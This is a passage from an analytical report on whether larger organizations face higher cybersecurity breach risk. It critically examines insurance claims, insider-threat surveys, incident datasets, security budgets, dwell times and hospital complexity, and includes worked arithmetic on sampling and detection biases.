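Litigation can't explain the pattern in Australia and New Zealand, where large firms had a higher claim rate than in the United States. Chubb describes the region's legal environment as relatively benign. The rate may be based on a small number of policies, since the region has few very large companies, but Chubb doesn't publish the number. The European ratio is also unstable. A year earlier, large firms there made claims 2.7 times as often as small ones. Claims data from one country and one year are therefore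 weak evidence of how much size raises the risk of a breach.

### What money misses

Money is a reasonable measure of a breach's seriousness when the breach stops work, leads to a ransom payment or ends in court, because the invoices, settlements and lost sales can be added up. But the victim's own costs can still leave out much of the damage. Chubb cites an estimate that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy £1.9 billion and affected over 5,000 organizations. The carmaker reported a pre-tax loss of £485 million. Damage to others is likely to be greatest when the victim is large, because more suppliers and customers depend on it.

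The theft of a secret may cause no loss that shows up in the victim's accounts. The victim still has its copy and can keep working, and it may not be legally required to notify anyone. If a competitor later releases a similar product, the victim may never connect its lost sales with the theft.

An insurance claim can leave out the value of stolen information, as another of Chubb's cases shows. Attackers stole and later published over 575,000 documents from an academic institution and its publishing arm, including government research and future exam papers. Chubb puts the loss at $14.2 million, made up of costs such as incident response and business interruption, and doesn't mention any value for the research itself. If the attackers had copied the research quietly and left everything running, there might have been no claim.

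The other sources share this weakness. The Cyentia Institute acknowledges that its loss figures usually leave out indirect and intangible harm. NetDiligence's summary of the data involved has no separate category for trade secrets, and it lists the data as "other" or unknown in 75% of claims.

IBM puts the cost of stolen intellectual property at $178 per record in the 2025 edition. A per-record figure makes some sense for a large collection of documents, but not for a chemical formula or a frontier lab's model weights, where a single theft could give away most of what the owner has spent years developing. The smallest breach in that edition involved 2,960 records, so the theft of one file, however valuable, would have been too small to include.

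## Insider-threat surveys and the number of employees

In the 2026 edition of the best-known survey of insider incidents, organizations with more than 75,000 employees spent an average of $28.4 million a year on such incidents, compared with $8.9 million at those with fewer than 500. The cost per employee, however, was at least 47 times as high at the small organizations. Most of the spending was on mistakes and stolen passwords, so the higher totals at large organizations are weak evidence that having more employees with access to valuable files raises the risk of theft.

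### Malice, carelessness and stolen accounts

An insider incident is harm done through legitimate access. It can happen in ways that have little in common:

- A malicious insider misuses access on purpose, for example by copying designs before joining a competitor.
- A careless insider emails a customer list to the wrong address or leaves a laptop on a train.
- An outsider takes over an employee's account, often with a password obtained by phishing.

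Training can prevent some mistakes, and two-factor authentication makes a stolen password less useful, but neither stops an employee who logs in normally and intends to steal.

Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) reports the cost of each type of insider incident separately, then adds these costs to get its headline figure of $19.5 million a year per organization.

| Type of incident | Share of incidents | Yearly incidents per organization | Average cost per incident | Yearly cost per organization |
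|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless or negligent insider | 53% | 13.8 | $747,107 | $10.3 million |
| Malicious or criminal insider | 27% | 6.3 | $742,125 | $4.7 million |
| Outsider with stolen credentials | 20% | 5.3 | $842,462 | $4.5 million |

Nearly three-quarters of the incidents involved no malicious employee. If malicious incidents fell by half while careless ones doubled, the total would rise by about 42%, and a reader who saw only the total would conclude that insiders had become more dangerous.

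Ponemon counts any harmful, unethical or illegal use of data access as malicious, so the 27% covers more than theft. Its careless category is also broad and includes forgetting to install software updates.

Another Ponemon survey, sponsored by the security company OPSWAT, has the same problem. BetaNews' *Insider breaches hit 61 percent of enterprises* reports that 61% of organizations had suffered file-related breaches caused by negligent or malicious insiders in the past two years. Unlike the larger study, this survey includes organizations that had no such breach, so it can estimate how common they are, but it doesn't separate malicious insiders from negligent ones. Its average cost of $2.7 million per incident is more than three times the figure for either kind of insider in the table, so the cost seems to depend heavily on what Ponemon asks about.

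### How Ponemon chooses organizations

For the 2026 edition, Ponemon interviewed 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organizations in North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. For the 2025 edition, DTEX (2025) reports 8,306 interviews and an average yearly cost of $17.4 million, and Ponemon Institute's *The Security Risk Organizations Should Not Ignore* (2025) reports 349 organizations and 7,868 incidents.

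Ponemon Institute's *2022 Cost of Insider Threats Global Report* (2022) and *2025 Ponemon Insider Threat Report* (2025) cover only organizations that had at least one "material" insider incident, so neither can give an incident rate. Ponemon also recruits only victims for the interviews in IBM's breach study. The insider-threat samples are unusual in other ways too. Half of the companies in the 2022 report had more than 5,000 employees, whereas fewer than 1% of American employers have even 500. In the 2025 report, 81% of the organizations had a program for managing insider risk, which means they had people looking for incidents and records to consult when an interviewer asked about them.

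DTEX, the study's sponsor, sells software that detects risky employee behaviour, so it benefits when companies worry about insiders. In its commentary on the 2025 edition, DTEX uses the high costs at large companies to argue for security products that work at scale. According to the web page for the 2026 edition, Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report*, companies with an insider-risk program avoid seven incidents and save $8.2 million. These companies may differ from others in many other ways, so the savings may not come from the programs.

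The method also makes the cost hard to interpret. In the 2026 edition, technology, including licences for software used to respond to incidents, accounts for 30% of the average cost. A company that buys more of this software could therefore appear to have a more expensive insider problem even if its employees behave as before.

Ponemon Institute says that insider incidents are becoming more frequent, but its own counts don't clearly support this. Dividing the incidents by the organizations in each edition gives

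- 2018: 3,269 / 156 ≈ 21.0
- 2022: 6,803 / 278 ≈ 24.5
- 2025: 7,868 / 349 ≈ 22.5
- 2026: 7,490 / 354 ≈ 21.2

The total more than doubled after 2018 because Ponemon studied more than twice as many organizations. As evidence of an increase, Ponemon cites the share of organizations with more than 20 incidents, which rose from 57% in the previous edition to 68% in the 2026 edition. However, that share was already 67% in 2022.

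Another inconsistency is that the averages for the three types in the 2026 table add up to 25.4 incidents per organization instead of 21.2. Perhaps each average leaves out organizations that had no incidents of that type. If so, the yearly cost of $19.5 million is too high, because it comes from multiplying these averages by the cost per incident. With 21.2 incidents, it would be about $16 million.

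### Dividing by the number of employees

The 2022 and 2026 editions both give costs for the smallest and largest organizations. Ponemon doesn't report the average headcount in each group, but the headcount cutoffs for the groups limit what the cost per employee could be.

| | 2022 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost, fewer than 500 employees | $8.13 million | $8.9 million |
| Yearly cost, more than 75,000 employees | $22.68 million | $28.4 million |
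| Large relative to small | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
| Cost per employee, small | at least $16,260 | at least $17,800 |
| Cost per employee, large | at most $302 | at most $379 |

For 2026, the cost per employee is at least $17,800 ($8.9 million / 500) in the smallest organizations and at most about $379 ($28.4 million / 75,000) in the largest, so it is at least 47 times lower in the largest. The scaling exponent for the total cost is at most ln 3.2 / ln 150 ≈ 0.23, which means that the total cost grows much more slowly than headcount. IBM's study found a similarly narrow gap in cost between small and large organizations.

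Larger companies also have fewer incidents per employee. In the 2022 edition, the number of incidents per company ranged from 1 to 46 and tended to rise with headcount. A company with over 75,000 employees therefore had at most 0.6 incidents per 1,000 employees, while a company with fewer than 500 had at least 2.

The costs at small organizations seem too high to be typical. At $200,000 in revenue per employee, a firm with 500 employees would bring in $100 million a year, and $8.9 million would be about 9% of that. In the insurance claims that Verizon analyzed, only the worst 2.5% of cases cost small and medium businesses more than 7% of revenue. If incidents at small organizations cost the same as the average in Ponemon's study, about $766,000, then $8.9 million would imply nearly 12 incidents a year. With the usual mix of types, about three of those would involve a malicious employee, and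 few firms of that size can have that many every year.

Public records suggest that most insider incidents, such as a careless email, cost much less than three-quarters of a million dollars. The Cyentia Institute puts the median loss from accidental disclosures and insider misuse at $6,900 in 2024, down from $150,200 in 2008. One incident in ten cost more than $1.6 million, so the average must be far above the median. Cyentia's figures also usually omit indirect costs.

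### Why more employees mean more incidents

A larger employer should have more insider incidents even if its staff are no riskier. If each of $n$ employees has the same independent chance $p$ of causing an incident in a year, then

$$\text{expected incidents} = np \qquad \text{chance of at least one} = 1-(1-p)^n$$

The first grows in proportion to headcount, and the second approaches 100%.

Verizon reports that its data contributor NetClean studied almost 270,000 work computers and found that about 1 in 500 employees had used a company device to view extremist, exploitative or similarly compromising material. Verizon suggests that such employees may be easier to blackmail, though NetClean's figure doesn't show that anyone had blackmailed them. At a rate of 1 in 500, a group of 50 people has about a 10% chance of including at least one such employee, and a group of 500 has a 63% chance. A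 company of 75,000 would have 150 on average.

On this reasoning, organizations with 75,000 employees should have 150 times as many insider incidents as those with 500. Ponemon finds that the larger organizations' costs are only about three times as high. That could mean large employers control their staff much better, but Ponemon's way of choosing organizations would also narrow the gap. Suppose every employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing data in a given year.

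| | 500 employees | 75,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Expected thefts per year | 0.05 | 7.5 |
| Chance of at least one theft | 4.9% | 99.9% |
| Average thefts at employers with at least one | 1.03 | 7.5 |
| Thefts per 1,000 employees at those employers | 2.1 | 0.1 |

A study that included only employers with at least one theft would find about 20 times as many thefts per employee at the small ones, even though the staff are equally honest, because it would leave out 95% of the small employers and almost none of the large ones.

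This bias is strong for rare events like deliberate theft but weak for common ones. If small organizations really average a dozen insider incidents a year, few would have a year without any, and excluding those few would hardly change the result. The steep fall in Ponemon's cost per employee therefore probably has other causes too. Some costs, such as buying monitoring software and setting up an investigation, may not grow much with headcount, and the small organizations that agree to take part may have unusually serious problems.

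The risk that an insider steals a particular secret depends on how many people can reach it, so total headcount may be the wrong denominator. If each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the secret in a given year, a firm that grows from 500 employees to 5,000 but keeps the number with access at 50 still has a 0.5% yearly risk of theft. If access grows with the workforce, from 50 people to 500, the risk rises to about 5%. Neither Ponemon nor Verizon reports how many people had access to the data that insiders took.

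### Insider misuse in incident records

Incident records differ greatly from Ponemon's survey results. Verizon's category of privilege misuse, which covers employees who deliberately abuse their access, made up 8% of breaches in the 2024 report, 7% in 2025 and 3% in 2026. In Cyentia's data, insider misuse has never ranked above fourth among nine types of incident, and its share has declined markedly. Cyentia's category also includes misuse by trusted third parties, so the share for employees alone must be lower.

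Deliberate misuse isn't always theft. In the 2026 edition, Verizon attributes 60% of misuse breaches to convenience, as when an employee breaks the rules by emailing company data to a personal account to work from home. Financial motives appear in 33% and espionage in 4%. If those percentages hold for all 766 misuse breaches, about 250 involved a financial motive and about 30 involved espionage, out of more than 22,000 breaches of all kinds. Ponemon might well classify the employee working from home as careless, so its malicious category and Verizon's misuse category don't match.

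Misuse's share of breaches fell by half, but the number of cases fell by at most about 14%, or 22% allowing for rounding, and may even have risen. This rough limit comes from Verizon's figures for basic web application attacks, which mostly use stolen passwords. Verizon reports that these breaches rose in number to 2,281 while falling from 18% to 10% of the total, so the 2025 edition must have had fewer than about 12,700 breaches in all (2,281 / 0.18). Misuse was 7% of those, or at most about 890 cases, compared with 766 a year later. Most of the drop in share came from growth in other breaches, including the ransomware and espionage cases that Verizon collected in bulk.

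Cyentia's trend has the same problem. Total incidents in its data grew more than sixfold between 2008 and 2024, so the number of insider cases fell only if their share dropped by about 85% or more. Cyentia suggests that stealing data in person has become less common because remote attacks are easier to repeat on many victims, and that encryption and data-handling rules have helped. That makes sense for criminals choosing a method, but less for an engineer who already has access to designs and wants to take them to a new job.

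Many insider cases also go undetected. Verizon warns they are hard to detect because employees use access their employer granted. It recommends reviewing the recent activity of departing people who had access to sensitive data, a check it says has caught numerous breaches in its dataset. Employers that don't make this check presumably miss similar cases. Verizon attributes part of the recent decline to changes in its contributors and in how well they can detect and report malicious insiders.

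Regional differences in Verizon's data show how much the results depend on who contributes. Insiders were involved in 20% of the breaches Verizon recorded in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but in only 1% of those in the Asia-Pacific region. Workforces are unlikely to differ that much. Verizon says its view of each region depends on disclosure laws and on where its contributors do business.

The best explanation for the falling insider shares is therefore that other recorded breaches multiplied while an unknown number of insider cases stayed hidden. The records contain little evidence that employees have become more honest.

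Verizon's figures also provide almost no information about size, since Verizon seems to know the victim's size mainly in extortion cases. In the UK government's survey, which is more useful here, unauthorized access by staff, including accidents, was about six times as common at large businesses as at businesses overall. The difference in headcount is much greater than that, which again suggests a lower rate per employee at large businesses, though only a handful of large businesses reported such access.

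### North Korean IT workers

Some people become insiders by lying about who they are. Verizon's 2026 report examines North Korean IT workers who use stolen identities to get remote jobs. Local accomplices keep the employers' laptops in "laptop farms" so the workers appear to be in the right country. Some employers were surprised to learn that a top-performing recruit was one of these workers.

Verizon estimates that the workers have used 15,000 possible stolen identities, and that a typical worker uses three to five at any given time. Dividing gives

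- 15,000 / 5 = 3,000 workers
- 15,000 / 3 = 5,000 workers

Verizon concludes that the number could be in the low thousands, with considerable uncertainty. The division works only if all the identities were in use at once. If workers had abandoned half of them, the range would be 1,500 to 2,500. DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, also helped inform this analysis. It was one of Verizon's research partners for the report, and Verizon cites its work on these workers.

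The cases show that a remote interview can confirm that an applicant is able to do the job without confirming who they are. A background check may also fail if it examines the person whose identity the applicant stole. Verizon recommends verifying identity at several points in the hiring process and scrutinizing applicants' backgrounds more closely. The workers have mainly sought programming and data engineering jobs, but they have recently moved into human resources and marketing. Other researchers have found them applying for AI jobs.

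Most of the activity that Verizon reviewed was aimed at earning wages, so the estimate is not a count of data thefts. Some industry sources suggest that the workers also help state-sponsored groups gain access to their employers, but Verizon didn't have enough data to confirm this.

The analysis also doesn't show whether large employers are more at risk. Verizon found cases in many industries but didn't report the victims' sizes, and employers don't have to disclose that they hired such a worker. The number of workers doesn't indicate the number of employers, since one worker may hold several jobs.

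An employer's risk of hiring someone under a stolen identity probably depends more on how many people it hires remotely than on its total headcount. If one in 2,000 remote technical hires were such an impostor, an employer making 20 of these hires a year would have a 1% chance of hiring at least one, and an employer making 1,000 would have a 39% chance. A software company with 200 employees, all hired remotely, could therefore face a greater risk than a manufacturer with 20,000 employees who mostly work on site.

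## Security staff, controls and detection capacity by size

Larger organizations have more of nearly every type of defence. In Britain, 76% of large businesses have a formal incident response plan, compared with 21% of micro businesses. Security budgets also grow with company size, but more slowly than revenue, so large companies have many more security staff in total but probably fewer per employee. It is hard to show that the extra defences make breaches rarer, because the organizations that attackers target most also tend to buy the most protection.

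### Controls in the UK survey

As well as asking about attacks, the UK government asked businesses in its 2025/2026 survey which precautions they take:

| Precaution | All businesses | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backups of any kind | 88% | 95% | 90% |
| Logging or monitoring | 48% | 80% | 91% |
| Two-factor authentication | 47% | 79% | 90% |
| Policy to install security updates within 14 days | 34% | 56% | 73% |
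| List of critical assets | 29% | 59% | 70% |
| Formal incident response plan | 25% | 57% | 76% |
| Staff training in the past year | 19% | 54% | 84% |
| Review of immediate suppliers' risks | 15% | 30% | 48% |

Among British micro businesses, 43% require two-factor authentication, 14% train their staff and 12% review their suppliers. These figures are close to those for all British businesses because most are micro businesses.

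The gap between large and small businesses is widest for precautions that take staff time, which the smallest businesses have least of. Backups, which often come with ordinary cloud software, are about as common at large businesses as at businesses overall. But large businesses are about twice as likely as micro businesses to use two-factor authentication, nearly four times as likely to have a response plan, and six times as likely to train staff.

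Asking businesses only whether they require two-factor authentication probably overstates how well large ones are covered. The government counts a yes if a business requires it for its network or for any application. A firm with 300 applications could therefore answer yes while leaving 50 of them without it, whereas a firm with one email system can cover everything by changing one setting. Older equipment also makes full coverage harder. One large manufacturer told interviewers that its machines run on old software that would not meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed standard for basic technical controls.

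The question about monitoring has the same weakness, because a business passes if it uses any security monitoring tool or monitors user activity at all, even if nobody reads the alerts at night. When the government checked for action in all ten areas of its security guidance, only 30% of large businesses, 13% of medium ones and 3% of businesses overall passed.

Small businesses may also have more protection than they report. An owner or senior manager usually answered for a micro business, and only 3% of these businesses had someone in an IT role looking after security. An owner may not know that the company's email provider already requires a second login step.

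### Budgets and staff per employee

Jones (2026) reports in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* that security budgets range from about $1 million a year at companies with revenue of $100 million or less to more than $30 million at those with revenue above $10 billion. The figures come from the latest survey of chief information security officers (CISOs) by IANS, a security research and advisory company, and Artico Search, an executive search firm.

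The table uses these budgets to give a rough estimate of security staff per employee. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (2026), software takes 35% of the average security budget and staff take two percentage points more, or 37%. The other inputs are assumptions of $200,000 in revenue per employee and $185,000 in cost per security employee.

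| | Revenue of $100 million | Revenue of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Security budget | $1 million | $30 million |
| Budget as a share of revenue | 1% | 0.3% |
| Employees | 500 | 50,000 |
| Security staff | 2 | 60 |
| Security staff per 1,000 employees | 4 | 1.2 |

The larger company has 30 times as many security staff but fewer than a third as many per employee. The assumed cost of each security staff member doesn't affect this comparison as long as it is the same at both companies. If large companies pay their security staff more, as they probably do, the difference per employee is wider.

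The larger budget is the least certain number because "more than $30 million" has no upper limit. A company with $10 billion in revenue would need to spend $100 million to match the smaller company's security staffing per employee. IANS and Artico Search's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report*, based on 587 CISOs, puts the average budget at 0.69% of revenue, which would be $69 million at that company. It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that the larger company has fewer security staff per employee, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

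Between the two companies in the table, spending grows as revenue to the power of about 0.74. With more typical revenues for the two groups, perhaps $50 million and $20 billion, the exponent would be 0.57. Most estimates of the exponent for recorded incidents were between 0.5 and 0.7, so large and small companies may spend similar amounts per recorded incident. That could be because companies budget for the trouble they expect.

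Even one experienced security leader is expensive for a small company. Infosecurity Magazine's *Highest Paid US CISOs Earn Seven Times the Median Salary* (2026) gives median CISO pay of $342,000 at companies with less than $1 billion in revenue and $823,000 at those with $10 billion or more. The lower salary would take nearly all of the staff money in a $1 million security budget, while the higher one is less than 3% of a $30 million budget. A company with $100 million in revenue may well pay less than the median for its group, combine the job with another role, or do without a CISO.

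Large companies can also afford specialists. In another IANS survey, 65% of companies with at least $10 billion in revenue had a head of AI security, compared with 9% of companies with $1 billion to $10 billion and 6% of smaller ones (Coker, 2026, *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations*). The 65% figure comes from only 73 CISOs (Hinton, 2026, *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*), but sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. However, the share of CISOs who said that no single executive was accountable for AI governance varied little by company size, from 15% to 19%.

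CISOs with larger teams are less likely to say that they are short of people:

| Size of security team | Adequately staffed | Significantly understaffed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 6% | 29% |
| 10 to 50 | 10% | 14% |
| 50 to 99 | 23% | 9% |
| 100 or more | 22% | 2% |

These answers from the 2025 survey are opinions, and CISOs have an incentive to say they need more staff. IANS and Artico Search recommend using the data to argue for a bigger budget. But CISOs at organizations of every size have that incentive, so it doesn't explain why those with small teams are more likely to report understaffing. Even among CISOs with teams of 100 or more, about four in five say their staffing is less than adequate. IANS and Artico Search attribute this to more complex security programs and to hiring that typically lags behind the organization's growth.

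Their survey also has some evidence about how security budgets change as a company grows, which a comparison of small and large companies can't show directly. In 2025, 47% of CISOs said revenue was growing faster than their security budget and only 21% said the reverse, but the average ratio of budget to revenue stayed flat. In the 2026 survey, 55% of CISOs had flat or shrinking budgets, but 71% of companies backed by venture capital increased theirs. Young, well-funded companies may be an exception, although a bigger budget can still fall behind if the company grows faster.

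### The minimum cost of watching around the clock

A lower ratio of security staff to employees doesn't necessarily mean weaker defence, because some security work takes the same number of people at any size. Keeping an analyst on duty around the clock, for example, takes about five people, allowing for holidays and sickness. If a company needs a fixed number of security staff $F$, plus $v$ more for each of its $n$ employees, then

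$$\text{security staff per employee} = \frac{F}{n} + v$$

With five analysts for continuous monitoring and one more security employee per 1,000 staff, the requirements are

| Employees | Security staff needed | Per 1,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.05 | 101 |
| 500 | 5.5 | 11 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 55 | 1.1 |

All four companies in this example have the same analyst coverage, but the smallest would have to make a tenth of its workforce security analysts, which no ordinary business would do. At $185,000 each, five analysts cost $925,000 a year. That is nearly the whole $1 million budget of the smaller company in the earlier table, but only 3% of the larger company's budget.

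A company that watches its systems only during a 40-hour working week leaves them unwatched 76% of the time. An alert at 5 p.m. on a Friday would wait 64 hours, until Monday morning. Intruders can move much faster than that. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident response business, criminals who specialize in breaking in now hand their access to a second group after a median of 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. No analyst could respond in 22 seconds, but a night shift could catch the second group while it explores the network for something worth taking or locking.

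Small companies can avoid most of the fixed cost by sharing it. A monitoring company needs about ten analysts to keep two on duty at all hours, so if it has 100 clients, each pays for a tenth of an analyst. The UK government finds that 44% of micro, 64% of small and 70% of medium businesses have an external security provider, but only 42% of large ones do. It suggests that large businesses rely more on their own experts, while micro businesses may be unable to afford outside ones. In follow-up interviews, organizations with small teams said that access to a provider at all hours was a significant advantage.

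The survey doesn't show how many of these providers watch their clients' systems overnight, and some may only install software and answer questions. A shared analyst will know less about each client than an employee would. The provider also needs access to its clients' systems, so an intruder who gets into the provider may be able to reach many clients at once.

### CyberCube's scores

*Cyberattacks and Firm Size*, from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, examines whether companies' defences keep up with the threats they face. It uses March 2025 data from CyberCube, which scores thousands of companies on their exposure to attack and their security.

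The analysts compared companies' average scores by revenue in eight sectors. Exposure rose with revenue in every sector and was particularly high in finance. The security score followed a U shape in most sectors. Very small companies scored fairly well, those with revenue between $1 million and $10 million scored worst, and scores rose sharply from there to the largest companies.

CyberCube's scores come from a model, not from counts of breaches, so they reflect its makers' assumptions as well as the evidence. If the model treats revenue as a sign that attackers will be interested, its exposure score will rise with revenue whether or not large companies suffer more attacks.

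The U shape is harder to interpret because the security score combines a company's preparedness with its susceptibility to attack. A company can score well because criminals ignore it. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers and a simple subtraction, which is not CyberCube's formula.

| | Very small firm | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness | 20 | 30 | 80 |
| Susceptibility to attack | 10 | 40 | 60 |
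| Preparedness minus susceptibility | 10 | −10 | 20 |

Preparedness rises with each step up in company size, but the combined score is U-shaped, with the smallest and largest companies scoring higher than those in between. The Office of Financial Research says attackers mostly leave very small companies alone because their modest data offer little ransom. This makes these companies' defences appear strong.

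The British survey also suggests that very small companies are not unusually well defended. At $200,000 of revenue per employee, companies with revenue of $1 million to $10 million would have about 5 to 50 employees, which includes the larger micro businesses and nearly all small ones. Small businesses in the survey take more precautions than micro businesses. For example, 33% train their staff, compared with 14% of micro businesses, and 52% have a formal security policy, compared with 31%.

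Part of the dip may still be real. The Office of Financial Research reports that some basic technology, including systems for recovery and for collecting security alerts, does not improve with company size, so some companies become worth attacking before they have matching defences. Most other sources would put the companies it calls "mid-size", at the bottom of the curve, in their smallest group, so the dip is weak evidence about companies with hundreds of employees.

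### How long intruders go unnoticed

Monitoring should shorten dwell time, the time an intruder goes undetected. In Mandiant's investigations during 2025, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage and for North Korean IT workers hired under false identities, the median was 122 days. These intruders try to keep their access as long as possible.

In Mandiant's investigations, victims found the first evidence of the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. Outsiders told them in 34% of cases, and the attackers did in 14%. In ransomware cases, the attackers told the victim 44% of the time. The share of victims who learned of the intrusion from someone else, nearly half, gives some idea of how many intrusions a survey of victims could miss.

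Neither these headline figures nor IBM's average of 183 days to identify a breach is broken down by victim size. An article reposted by longform.social gives Mandiant's median dwell time as 9 days when the victim found the intrusion and 25 days when an outsider reported it. If large organizations find more intrusions themselves, their dwell times may be shorter. But the intrusions that victims find may be easier to spot, so better monitoring may not explain the whole difference.

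Even if someone published dwell times by organization size, comparing them would require care, because better detection can raise the median. A company that has found three intruders, after 5, 10 and 15 days, has a median dwell time of 10 days. If it then installs better monitoring and discovers two more who have been inside for 300 and 400 days, its median rises to 15 even though the company is safer. The rise in Mandiant's overall median probably has more to do with the mix of cases than with better detection, since Mandiant attributes it largely to espionage and North Korean workers.

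Victims also lose evidence when intrusions go undetected for a long time. Mandiant describes 90 days as a standard period for keeping activity logs. The median dwell time for espionage intrusions was 122 days, so at least half of the victims would have deleted the records of the intruder's entry before discovering the intrusion if they kept logs for only 90 days. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that gives attackers lasting access, went undetected for an average of 393 days. Such attackers favour equipment at the edge of a network that can't run ordinary detection software, so a large business could monitor every laptop and still miss them.

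### Why better-defended organizations can report more breaches

Among businesses in the British survey that identified an attack, 70% of large ones suffered a cyber crime, compared with 40% of micro ones. Large businesses had more controls, but the comparison does not show that controls are useless or harmful.

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Woods and Böhme, 2021) reviews research on the causes and costs of cyber incidents. Woods and Böhme warn that simple statistical comparisons can give spurious results about security. In their proposed causal model, hidden factors produce the outcomes, and researchers measure those factors through indirect signs. An organization's level of security is one hidden factor, and a survey answer about two-factor authentication is only a sign of it. Simple comparisons can go wrong in at least three ways.

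One is that attackers may try harder against organizations with more controls. A bank and a bakery make a simple example. The bank faces 20 serious attacks a year and each has a 2% chance of success, while the bakery faces two and each has a 10% chance. The chance of at least one breach is

- bank: 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%
- bakery: 1 − 0.90² = 19%

The bank stops a larger share of attacks than the bakery, and its controls may be excellent, but it is still more likely to have a breach. With the bakery's defences, the bank's chance of a breach would be 88%.

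Differences in detection make the gap in reported breaches larger than the gap in actual breaches. If the bank notices 90% of its breaches and the bakery notices 40%, their chances of reporting at least one are about 30% and 8%. The bank is then almost four times as likely as the bakery to report a breach, although it is 1.7 times as likely to have one.

Surveys that ask about present controls and past breaches, including the UK government's, can also mislead because some firms add controls after a breach. The UK government reports that 61% of businesses took action to prevent further incidents after their most disruptive breach or attack, most often by changing staff training or other working practices. For example, suppose 100 firms start the year without monitoring and 20 of them have a breach. If 10 of those 20 then install monitoring and no other firm does, a survey at the end of the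 year would find that all 10 firms with monitoring had a breach in the past 12 months, compared with 10 of the 90 firms without it, or 11%. Monitoring would seem to multiply the risk by nine, although it was not in place when the breaches happened.

### Evidence that controls work

Gandal and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions*, write that little is known about which security investments reduce the risk of an incident, or by how much. They add that common security frameworks lead firms to measure whether they follow a process, not whether it works. Their study controlled for characteristics that make some firms more attractive to attackers, and used instrumental variables to separate the effect of security controls from the reasons firms adopt them. With these corrections, adopting more controls reduced the likelihood of a breach.

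An instrumental variable has to influence whether a firm adopts controls without affecting its risk of a breach in any other way. Customer demands for security are a possible example. One small British business told the government's interviewers that it was looking into Cyber Essentials purely because clients were asking for it. If clients made such requests more or less at random, researchers could compare the firms that received them with those that did not. But customers who insist on security may also entrust their suppliers with more valuable data, which would bias the comparison.

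Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) describes a study by the insurance broker Marsh that compared companies' security controls with their incidents. Companies that rehearsed their response to an attack, or hired people to simulate one, had better outcomes than those that didn't. Software that monitors laptops and servers for signs of intrusion was associated with fewer breaches, and with a further reduction in risk for each 25% increase in the share of devices covered.

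Full coverage is harder to achieve in larger organizations. A firm with 20 laptops can protect all of them in an afternoon, while a company with 50,000 devices and 98% coverage still has 1,000 unmonitored. Although the larger company's security program is far more advanced, an intruder can get in through any one of those 1,000 devices.

Marsh's findings are correlations, and well-run companies may have both better controls and fewer breaches for other reasons. Marsh suggests that exercises often prompt investment elsewhere in the security program, so some of the benefit may come from that investment. However, the biases described in the previous section would make controls look less effective than they are, so finding fewer breaches at well-protected companies is moderately good evidence that the controls help.

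Cognizant's *Cybersecurity's new AI baseline* (2026), a poll of 201 American security leaders by a technology services company, is weaker evidence. Organizations where a CISO led security reported the most incidents, which Cognizant attributes to better detection. That is plausible, but the poll can't rule out that these organizations are larger or face more attacks. Cognizant also reports fewer incidents at organizations with strong detection, whereas its explanation would suggest more. The sample also looks unusual, since 97% had increased their budgets in a year when most of IANS's respondents had not.

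Following the same organizations over time would help establish whether their controls came before or after their incidents. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* repeatedly interviews medium and large businesses and high-income charities, and compares each organization's first interview with its second. Its fifth round took place between June and August 2025. It excludes businesses with fewer than 50 employees, so it can't test whether controls protect small businesses as well as large ones.

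## Whether complexity, rather than size, raises the risk

Large organizations are usually more complex than small ones, with more kinds of software, more services and more independent departments. If this complexity raises the risk of a breach, a large but simple organization could be safer than a smaller, more complex one. Most of the evidence comes from American hospitals. The most complex hospital groups were 29% more likely than average to have a breach, and hospitals going through a merger had about twice the breach rate of hospitals that merged later. But more than half of the rise in hacking around mergers came before the hospitals would have started joining their computer systems, so complex technology can't fully explain the rise.

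### Why size and complexity are hard to separate

In 1999 the security researcher Bruce Schneier called complexity the worst enemy of security. According to the essay *Complexity Is the Worst Enemy of Security* (2025), he reasoned that complex systems are easier to attack and harder to secure than simple ones.

If he is right, large organizations could have more breaches even if size itself did nothing. Suppose that simple organizations have a 4% yearly chance of a breach and complex ones have a 12% chance, whatever their size. If 80% of large organizations and 20% of small ones are complex, the average rates are

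- large: 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 4% = 10.4%
- small: 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 4% = 5.6%

An analyst who recorded only size would conclude that large organizations face nearly twice the risk that small ones do. To test whether size itself is the cause, the analyst would have to compare large simple organizations with small simple ones, and there may be few large simple ones to study.

Growth may also cause the complexity, which would make complexity one of the ways size raises risk rather than a rival explanation. The whole difference between 5.6% and 10.4% would then matter to an organization deciding whether to grow. An organization that has already decided to grow would have more reason to ask how much of that difference it can avoid by staying simple.

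*Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches* shows that complexity and size are closely related. It compares 205 yearly records from breached hospitals with 2,405 from hospitals that never had a breach.

| | Breached | Never breached | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average beds | 349 | 225 | 1.5 |
| Spending on health IT capital | $32.4 million | $10.8 million | 3.0 |
| Spending on health IT staff | $8.5 million | $2.2 million | 3.9 |
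| Share that are teaching hospitals | 61% | 7% | 9.2 |

The breached hospitals were larger, but they differed far more in technology and teaching status than in number of beds. They spent about $24,500 per bed on IT staff, compared with $9,800 at hospitals without a breach. Teaching hospitals presumably have more temporary staff, research projects and outside partners, all of which add complexity. However, a breach may lead a hospital to spend more on IT, and a hospital with more IT staff may notice more breaches.

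### What hospitals have to report

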